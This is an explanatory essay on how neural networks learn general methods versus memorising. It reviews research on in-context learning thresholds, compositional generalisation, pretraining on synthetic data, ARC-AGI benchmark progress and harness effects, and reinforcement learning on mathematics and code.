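But broad data can't be the whole explanation either. For any finite list of training tasks, the memorising formula has the lowest possible training error, so a network above the threshold does well on new tasks by using ridge regression, which fits the training tasks less well. Something in the learner must favour that method. As in the no-free-lunch example, the data allowed more than one solution, and a prior determined which one the learner found. Raventós and colleagues suspected a built-in bias towards simpler solutions. When they added an explicit penalty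 on large network weights, the threshold fell, though the predictions also got worse.

### Why the switch happens

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in several settings, including one about drawing balls from urns. Work in 2026 has mostly focused on explaining this shift.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used sequences of ten symbols generated by Markov chains, in which each symbol's probability depends only on the one before it. A network can memorise its training chains and identify which one produced the sequence, or it can count which symbol has usually followed the current one so far, which works for any chain. Recognising a memorised chain takes a shorter sequence than counting does, so memorising has an advantage when the tasks repeat.

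The network counts with a circuit called an induction head. In the sequence A C B A C D A, the first layer records the previous symbol at each position, so both Cs get the label "after A". The current symbol is A, so the second layer finds the two Cs with that label and predicts another C.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised and never developed the counting circuit. They explain this as a competition in which the circuit that predicts better early on gets used more, receives more of the training signal and crowds out the other. To test this, they slowed learning in the counting circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain each sequence came from made memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold.

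They also trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, giving each network different random starting weights. Some developed the counting circuit quickly, while others still lacked it after 50,000 training steps. With this many chains, whether the same data and training procedure produced a general method depended on chance.

Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network learned to count and later went back to memorising. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues think it has no room to store all the chains and so keeps counting indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is less certain than 94, since it comes partly from extrapolating how long the counting phase lasted. Their explanation fits an earlier result from Raventós and colleagues, who found that making a small transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, up to a point. A larger network may therefore need more varied data before it settles on a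 general method.

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) trained a much simpler learner, kernel regression, on the linear tasks. It combines fixed features of the input and can't develop new ones, so it can't build a circuit such as an induction head. It still went through similar stages as the amount of training data grew. It first predicted from the average of the training tasks. It then learned a term that multiplies the new input by Σxy, the numerator of the one-coefficient ridge formula, and this was enough to handle new tasks fairly well. The more complicated terms that pull each estimate towards the nearest training task came later.

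On this account, the general method is an unfinished version of the memorising one, and the network generalises because it learns simple things first. Raventós and colleagues had argued that too little training didn't explain the threshold, because it didn't move when they trained small transformers four times as long, for 2 million steps. That reasonable check can't rule out memorising after a hundred times as long. A network with too little room to memorise its tasks, as in the explanation of the 7,000-chain threshold, might never memorise them.

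Turnbull and Simon also argue that the number of tasks matters less than how they are spread out. For tasks with three coefficients, they chose only four training tasks, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that they averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. After training on these four, a simple network without learned features handled new tasks almost perfectly, and it still hadn't memorised the training tasks after a billion samples. With a sample of 256 tasks, each with eight coefficients, ordinary transformers started to generalise but then memorised the tasks. When they adjusted the 256 tasks to match the statistics of a true bell curve up to the fourth order, the transformer kept generalising throughout training.

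These results refine the general-data view. The number of tasks probably seemed so important because a large random sample of tasks is usually well spread out. But ten thousand tasks that all vary in the same few ways could teach a network less than a handful that differ in the right ways.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found a related effect by restricting the training tasks to a range of directions. With a narrow range and many tasks, a model could solve new tasks inside the range but not outside it. Once the range reached about 120°, the model could also solve tasks in almost the opposite direction, at 175°. Making the network deeper or adding coefficients didn't change the threshold of about 120°.

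Two mathematical models show the same order of events. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) treats documents as mixtures of topics. The general solution comes first if there are enough topics, and it lasts longer the more topics there are. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks but falls steadily when there are many.

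The learner still matters. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that learns its own. More varied training improved both learners' performance on new tasks, but the fixed-feature learner became less accurate on its training tasks.

### A hundred thousand invented grammars

Someone who learns the verb "to skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards" or "skip around a cone twice". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability to recombine familiar parts, and so are poor models of the mind. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested whether a network could acquire the ability through practice.

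They invented a small language and taught it to people recruited online. "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the previous word's circle three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Blicket" alternates the words on either side, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the order of what comes before and after it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. The 25 people in the final sample studied 14 instructions with their answers, then worked out the answers to ten new ones.

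The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights, tiny by modern standards. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small languages, each with a randomly generated grammar, so it could not rely on a word meaning the same thing in each. These did not include the language that people had learned. In the test, the network received the 14 examples in its input, and its weights stayed fixed.

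| Percentage | People | Network |
|---|---:|---:|
| New instructions answered correctly | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

The close match in the first row partly reflects how the network was trained and tested. Lake and Baroni wanted to model human mistakes as well as successes, so they mixed human-like errors into the training at about the rate people made them. The network's figures also come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers sampled at random according to the network's own probabilities. When that network gave its most likely answer each time, it got everything right. The experiment shows that a standard network can learn to recombine words, but people and the network may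 do it differently despite their similar scores.

Two established tests give a cleaner comparison because they don't involve imitating people. In the first, a network sees the verb "jump" only once, by itself, and then has to carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". After ordinary training, a transformer got 99% of these instructions wrong. Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of network while repeatedly reassigning the meanings of words, so it had to look up each meaning in the examples, and the error rate fell to 0.2%. On the second test, which uses new nouns and verbs in English sentences, the error rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9%.

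But even after this training, the network got every answer wrong when the correct answer was longer than those in training or the instruction used one of three new kinds of sentence structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method lets a standard network follow new instructions only when the new language resembles the training languages.

Critics think Lake and Baroni's result doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that the two doubted that networks would reliably learn to combine parts correctly, not that some network could. It also describes several examples where Lake and Baroni's model still fails. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) objects to calling their method "meta-learning", or learning how to learn. In the usual kind of meta-learning, a network adjusts its weights on each new task and an outer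 process improves how it does so. Lake and Baroni's network is trained in a single round on many examples, which the paper considers closer to pretraining.

The second objection seems right about the procedure, but that makes the result more relevant to language models. If a single round of training on varied tasks can teach a network to learn from examples, pretraining on varied text could do the same without anyone designing it to. A related study, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, found that a network trained on many tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it learned better when similar examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

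Lake and Baroni's participants also had a lifetime of language behind them, so neither learner started from nothing. They suggest that children may improve at combining words through experience, and note that this ability seems to change considerably between infancy and preschool age, but they don't claim that children practise on thousands of artificial grammars. This suggestion is compatible with their result, but the experiment doesn't test it.

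### Training on random programs

Invented grammars are still a narrow kind of data. The broadest imaginable training set would contain every pattern a computer can produce. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate such a set in *Learning Universal Predictors*.

Their target was Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting any sequence. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. The probability of a sequence x is

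M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of a program in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. This is a precise version of a preference for simple rules. If the shortest program behind an endless sequence has N bits, the method predicts perfectly after fewer than N mistakes. But no computer can carry it out, since there are infinitely many programs and some never stop.

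Sampling from this distribution is much easier than calculating it. If random bits are run as programs on a general-purpose computer, shorter programs come up more often, in exactly the right proportion. A network that learned to predict the outputs perfectly would predict as Solomonoff induction does. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five types of network in three sizes on these outputs.

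Larger networks generally predicted better, and every type of network did better than a loose benchmark calculated from the programs themselves. Training also improved transformers' performance on a set of 15 tasks they had not trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The paper calls this transfer remarkable but describes the increase in accuracy as small.

This modest gain suggests that maximum breadth isn't ideal for a learner with limited time. A random program could in principle play chess or print Shakespeare, but nobody will ever see one that does. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that human text has an advantage because it comes from people working on the kinds of problems people want to solve. Text is narrower than the output of all programs, but it covers far more of what its users care about.

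The experiment also shows how much the type of network matters when the training data is the same. Transformers were often the best on sequences of the length used in training, but they failed to generalise to sequences four times as long. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, did much better on the longer sequences. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause may be the way these transformers marked positions. They were never trained on a label for position 257, so they may not have been able to use it. A different labelling scheme might help, but a person would have to build it into the network.

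### Cellular automata before English

Data without any subject matter can also help a network learn language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on patterns from cellular automata before training them on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, each following a rule that depends on its neighbours' states. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, each cell is either alive or dead. In this study, each cell on a 12-by-12 grid had one of ten states, and a small neural network with random weights determined the rule.

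Every sequence had a different rule, so a model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one, much as the transformers in the linear experiment had to work out the coefficients. The sequences contained no words or facts to memorise.

After training on 164 million tokens of automata data, the models had ordinary pretraining on web text, mathematics or code. Lee and colleagues measured the results with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Models that started with automata generally ended with a perplexity 4–6% lower than models that went straight to pretraining, and reached the same perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. In a model with 3 billion weights trained on 98 billion tokens of text, the benefit lasted throughout training.

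More surprisingly, the models that started with automata also did better than models that started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, nearly ten times as much data. After the same pretraining, the automata group had a 5% lower perplexity, and it had learned 1.4 times as fast. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model spends its early training on text learning shallow regularities, such as which words often appear together. Automata offer no such shortcuts, so the model has to practise inferring rules from the start.

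This comparison isn't quite a fair test of how useful 1.6 billion tokens of text are, because a developer with more text would normally mix it into the main training, and none of the baselines did that. Text may be a poor choice for a separate first stage. The result is better evidence that practice at inferring rules helps with language than that automata could replace text.

To find the source of the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network to random values between the two stages. Resetting the attention layers, which find and combine information from earlier positions, hurt performance the most. Keeping what the other main layers had learned from automata made no difference for code and slightly hurt performance on web text. These layers are often thought to store facts and patterns, so the results are what we would expect if the reusable skill is finding relevant information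 in the context.

A network trained on the automata also had 22 times as many heads that behave like part of an induction head as a network with random weights. This is weak evidence by itself, since almost any sensible training might produce some of these heads. It is more convincing alongside the resetting experiment, because induction heads are attention heads.

As the amount of automata data grew, the benefit kept increasing when each cell had two possible states but levelled off when it had ten or fifteen. The most useful patterns also depended on what the model was trained on next. Lee and colleagues measured each pattern's complexity by how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. Models later trained on web text gained most from patterns that compressed to more than 50% of their original size, while models later trained on code gained most from more regular patterns,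 which compressed to 30–40%. Web text compresses to 60–70% and the code to 32%, so the most useful patterns were roughly as complex as the data that followed.

The gains on reasoning tests were mixed. With 32 attempts per problem, models trained first on automata solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 36.6% for models without that training. On a collection of varied tasks, with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Programming scores did not improve significantly. All these models were far smaller than the leading ones and trained on much less text. A model trained on tens of trillions of tokens may learn to infer rules well enough from the text alone, in which case training on automata first would hardly matter.

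### A learning algorithm learned from data

Ridge regression is itself a learning algorithm, since it works out a rule from examples. Nobody programmed it into the transformer in the linear experiment, which came to behave like it because its training tasks were varied enough. The experiment therefore involves two learning algorithms, and each view of general intelligence is right about one of them. The general-algorithm view is right about the method the trained network uses, which it applies to whatever data is in the prompt. The broad-data view is right about the training procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which needed varied tasks to produce that method and produced only a memoriser when there were 64 tasks.

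Supporters of the general-algorithm view can still point out that these methods are general only within one family of tasks. A network that has learned ridge regression can find any set of coefficients, but it can't fit a curve. Lake and Baroni's network could learn a new language of the familiar type but not a new sentence structure. The main exception is the models trained on automata. Practice with grids helped them learn English, but they still needed billions of tokens of text. None of the small models learned a distant domain from a few examples, the way a person can.

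The training procedure and the network also had to be suitable. Competition between circuits during training can end in memorising, and a transformer can fail on longer sequences where an LSTM succeeds. Turnbull and Simon mention simplified transformers that can't represent the memorising formula, so memorising can never replace a general method in them. Broad data produces a general method only if the learner can represent one and tends to find it before, or instead of, memorising a large table of answers.

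It is unclear how far these thresholds apply to language models. In the linear experiment, each task is a list of coefficients, so researchers can count the tasks. But a web page about cooking might involve arithmetic, chemistry, following instructions and a joke. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to divide such text into tasks or measure how varied they are. Developers therefore can't calculate in advance whether a model's training is broad enough for it to learn an unfamiliar kind of problem, and have to test the model on such a problem to find out.

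## The ARC-AGI puzzles, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed a set of unfamiliar problems for this kind of test, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Later versions are called ARC-AGI. The puzzles need almost no knowledge, and each has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. For years, language models failed at nearly all of them. By the autumn of 2026 the best models could solve most of them, but it isn't obvious how much of the improvement came from better learning and how much from more suitable data.

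### Skill compared with priors and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could presumably learn other things, whereas a chess program's skill may come from its programmers.

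Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Slightly simplified, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the learner practised. Priors are how much of the solution the learner had before training, and experience is how much it got from training. *ARCLE* (2024), a paper on software for training programs on ARC puzzles, notes that the result rises with generalisation difficulty and falls with priors and experience.

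Suppose two learners reach the same level on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, after experience worth 0.3. One started with priors worth 0.1 and the other with priors worth 0.5. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the first and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the second. By this measure the first is twice as intelligent on this task, although they would get the same score on an ordinary exam.

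Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, which no general method can calculate exactly, so the puzzles are a practical substitute. Every solver gets the same few examples and, ideally, starts with the same basic assumptions.

The definition favours the general-algorithm view. If wide reading makes chemistry easy for someone, she gets less credit under the formula for learning it, while on the general-data view the reading is much of what makes her intelligent. But Chollet thinks the mind probably neither starts out blank nor consists of special-purpose programs.

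### From grids to games without instructions

An ARC puzzle usually has about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from the public set, the first grid is three cells wide and the second is nine.

```
Input        Output

■ · ■        ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
· · ·        · · · · · · · · ·
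· ■ ·        · ■ · · · · · ■ ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · ■ · ■ · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · ■ · · · ·
```

The rule divides the large grid into nine blocks, each the size of the small grid. The solver copies the whole small grid into every block whose position matches a coloured cell in the small grid, and leaves the other blocks empty.

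Chollet now runs the tests with the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as what an object is, how to count and whether one shape encloses another. Children usually acquire this knowledge before they are four. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but more complicated rules.

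ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games instead of fixed examples. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed, so it measures how much experience of the game the player needs. Chollet and colleagues hoped this would be the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

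ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the human success rate as 100%, but this doesn't mean everyone succeeds. According to the test's technical report, as quoted on the forum Elektrine, ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48%.

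### From almost nothing to almost everything

The first large improvement came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o had scored about 5% earlier that year, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored only 3.0% in May 2025. The winner of that year's open competition reached 24%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31%. ARC Prize listed a score of 92.5% in July 2026, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0% for its own GPT-6 Astra.

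Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading system scored under 1% when the benchmark came out. In the table below, a harness is the software that shows the model a game and carries out its moves. All the scores with a named harness are for the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to AI companies' servers during testing.

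| Date (2026) | Model | Score (%) | Harness |
|---|---|---:|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | Standard |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 | Not stated |

The last figure comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which says that ARC Prize confirmed it. The article also reports complaints that the model got stuck in loops on long tasks, and says it scored the same as GPT-6 Astra on an index of programming tests. The equal score isn't very surprising, since the improvement on the games was only from 99.9% to 100%. Still, a perfect score on short games doesn't show that a model can work reliably on long projects.

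### Training on similar puzzles

Better data could explain many of the gains on the first two versions. In 2024, ARC Prize tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this because those puzzles are meant to teach solvers the format and the basic concepts, but it means o3 had already trained on the kind of task it was tested on.

Chollet and colleagues found signs of similar practice in a later model. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using software that sent the grids as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses for those digits. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material. They warn that keeping the test puzzles private no longer gives full protection, because training on very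 similar public puzzles can prepare a model for them. They couldn't tell whether developers had done this on purpose or how much it had raised the scores.

Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help anyone find a rule, so the example shows little more than familiarity with the test. The 2025 competition offers better evidence that such practice helps. The winning team, NVARC, built on the previous year's winning method and relied heavily on artificial training puzzles.

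In early ARC-AGI-3 results, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the games, though it solved about 72% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. This gap also seemed to support the coverage reading, that the models had learned a format instead of a general ability to infer rules, but the harness caused part of the failure.

Chollet and colleagues make a broader claim that is close to the coverage reading. They think current reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their pretraining covers the necessary knowledge and something can check the answers. They accept that models can adapt to tasks somewhat outside their knowledge, but only if that knowledge covers the broader field.

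Solving a puzzle is also different from acquiring a skill. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that a correct output grid doesn't establish that the solver can use the rule elsewhere, and proposes testing the same rule across closely related tasks. For example, someone who understands the block-copying rule above should be able to say which small grid produced a given large one.

### More computing for each puzzle

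Models also improved because developers let them use more computing on each puzzle. In the 2024 test, o3 generated either 6 or 1,024 answers per puzzle. The larger number took 172 times as much computing and raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%. More reasoning isn't always useful, though. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

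Longer reasoning can help because the model has a chance to find its own mistakes. Chollet and colleagues quote a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its proposed solution might break one of a puzzle's constraints and looks for a different solution. Outside software can also make a model revise its answers. The company Poetiq wrote a program that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly propose and improve a solution, which raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

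The best competition entries of 2024 and 2025 also changed the model's weights during the test. In this method, called test-time training, the model trains on the few examples in each puzzle before it answers, so its weights differ slightly from puzzle to puzzle.

These methods get more out of the same examples, which counts in favour of the general-algorithm view. But people adapted them to the test. Chollet and colleagues describe the improvement programs they observed as specific to one domain, and think such programs still need a model with enough knowledge of that domain.

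### A model that remembers its own reasoning

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) partly attributes the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

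OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and summarised a long record instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but neither setting contains any information about the games.

ARC Prize then began reporting results from two harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and shortens long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning levels help separate the effect of memory from that of longer thinking.

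| Reasoning level | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

More reasoning usually helped a lot with the Standard harness, presumably because the model had to reconstruct what it had already worked out, but it made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. It had little or no private reasoning to preserve in that setting, so a better record of earlier play probably accounts for much of the gain from the adapter.

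A harness is ordinary software, but its memory is part of the learning algorithm under the definition used here, because it affects how experience in a game changes later moves. Astra's weights, and everything it had learned in training, were the same in both columns. The comparison is therefore unusually clean evidence that a better way of using experience can make a large difference without any change in the data.

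But the harness can't explain the whole improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news stories, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score still rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in a few weeks. With better memory settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones on which Astra scored 99.9%. Opus 4.8, for example, got 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI must have improved the model itself, by changing its data, its training method or both.

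Strands Agents, which makes tools for building AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. If this is right, the software would deserve even more credit. The score would be impressive on the semi-private games but much less so on the public ones, which any developer can practise on.

### Tiny networks with almost no data

Some much smaller systems had no broad data at all. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. The training looks for the shortest description of the puzzle,

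description length = bits needed to specify the solution + bits needed to correct its errors

In the block-copying puzzle, the large grid has 81 cells with ten possible colours each, so listing the colours one by one takes 81 × log₂10, or about 269 bits. A network that has learned the rule can produce the large grid from the small one using far fewer bits, and it fills in the missing answer with the same rule. This is a practical method related to Solomonoff induction, which also gives more weight to short explanations.

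Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low compared with those of large models, but remarkable for a network trained only on the puzzle it was solving.

Liao and Gu did build assumptions into the network, though. Swapping the colours or rotating or mirroring the grids doesn't change how it treats a puzzle. With nine interchangeable colours and eight ways to turn or mirror a grid, each puzzle has 9! × 8, or about 2.9 million, equivalent versions, and the network has to solve only one. It also has special layers for passing information across a grid in straight lines. These assumptions suit ARC very well but would be of little use for chemistry.

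Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It starts with a rough answer and some working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle and its current answer, then uses the notes to improve the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it only on ARC-style puzzles and on copies of them with different colours and orientations. The network learns from these copies much the same symmetries that Liao and Gu had built in.

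*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), by Hu and colleagues, suggests that the usual practice of presenting the puzzles as text also makes them harder. Hu and colleagues instead placed the grids on a canvas like pictures and used a standard type of image network. They trained it from scratch on ARC data, with copies of the puzzles at different sizes and positions, then trained it further on each test puzzle's examples. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. People also see the puzzles as pictures, while a language model has to work out from a row of digits which cells are above one another.

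These systems show that much of ARC-AGI-1 can be solved without language or broad data, so a language model's high score there is weak evidence for the general-data view. The same systems do much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where the best large models score over 90%. Broad pretraining may explain the gap, but large models also use far more computing power, and their developers may have trained them on many similar puzzles.

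### What people bring to the puzzles

The ARC puzzles can't establish Chollet and colleagues' claim that human reasoning, unlike that of AI systems, is not limited by knowledge. The designers restricted the puzzles to knowledge that practically everyone has from early childhood, so people never face one for which they lack the basic concepts. The designers also tested the later puzzles and games on people and kept only those that at least two could solve, so the human success rate of 100% is partly a result of this selection.

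People therefore rely on priors too. Someone who sees the block-copying puzzle already expects shapes to stay together and patterns to repeat at different sizes. The video-game players who took about eleven times as long when familiar visual cues disappeared would probably also struggle with ARC if they had to read it as rows of digits. Some of people's priors may be innate rather than learned from broad experience, but either way, ARC doesn't compare a pure human learning algorithm with a knowledgeable machine.

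Astra also needed less experience than people on the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

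This result counts against Patel's claim that pretrained models need huge numbers of examples for each new skill, at least for small games with fixed rules. It doesn't make Astra more intelligent than people by Chollet's formula, because the number of actions measures only experience within the game. Nobody knows how to measure the priors that a model gets from trillions of words, or that a person gets from evolution and childhood. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, partly because the real world is much more open-ended than the games.

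The simplest version of the coverage reading now looks unlikely, since it would require developers to have covered each game's rules in advance. A weaker version is still possible, because developers had six months to train models on the 25 public games and imitations of them, which could have taught the models a general routine for exploring small grid games. The reusable-skill reading explains the results more naturally, but outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without knowing what was in Astra's training data.

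The strongest ARC evidence for the general-algorithm view comes from CompressARC, which learns from a single puzzle, and from the difference between the harnesses. But CompressARC's success also depends on priors chosen with ARC in mind, and a better harness still needs a capable model.

Several of the best systems also resemble the general learner that builds narrow solvers. Test-time training makes a separate version of a network for each puzzle. According to ARC Prize (2026), the best open-source ARC-AGI-3 entry by June 2026 was a small language model that wrote and ran Python code as it played. When ARC Prize gave Astra similar tools, Astra wrote different programs for different games. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a route, added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. The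 ability to write such programs might help with chemistry, even though these particular programs would not.

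## Training on mathematics and code: does the skill reach other domains?

GPT-6 Astra could write programs for the ARC games partly because developers train models intensively in programming. Code and mathematics are the main subjects of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reusable-skill reading predicts that this training also helps with subjects such as medicine and planning, and the coverage reading predicts that it doesn't.

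### How a model learns from its own attempts

The training starts from a base model, which has finished pretraining. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

GRPO, a widely used method, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

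If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the incorrect ones, in proportion to these advantages. The reward doesn't show which step made an attempt succeed, so a pointless remark in a correct solution gets as much credit as the key idea. Over many problems, the credit given to pointless remarks mostly cancels out, because they also appear in failed attempts.

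Another rule keeps each round of changes small. The method divides a token's new probability by its old one and gives no further credit for increases once this ratio passes a limit such as 1.2. If a token had a 10% chance at the start of a round, the method gives no extra credit for raising it above 12% in that round.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.08%. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers therefore also need huge numbers of worked examples from human experts in every field, to make correct attempts common enough for the training to work.

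He is right that a model needs some early successes, but they don't have to come from experts in the same field. A model might also achieve them with skills it learned in pretraining or on easier problems, as the reusable-skill reading predicts.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this training lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. They gave base models and trained models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

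pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt at each problem rises from 5% to 30%, but if it gets a hundred attempts at each and only one has to succeed, its average falls from 99.4% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and mathematical questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

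The base models might have reached some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind them. For 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that a base model solved, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain correct solutions in programming, because they have to pass a set of tests.

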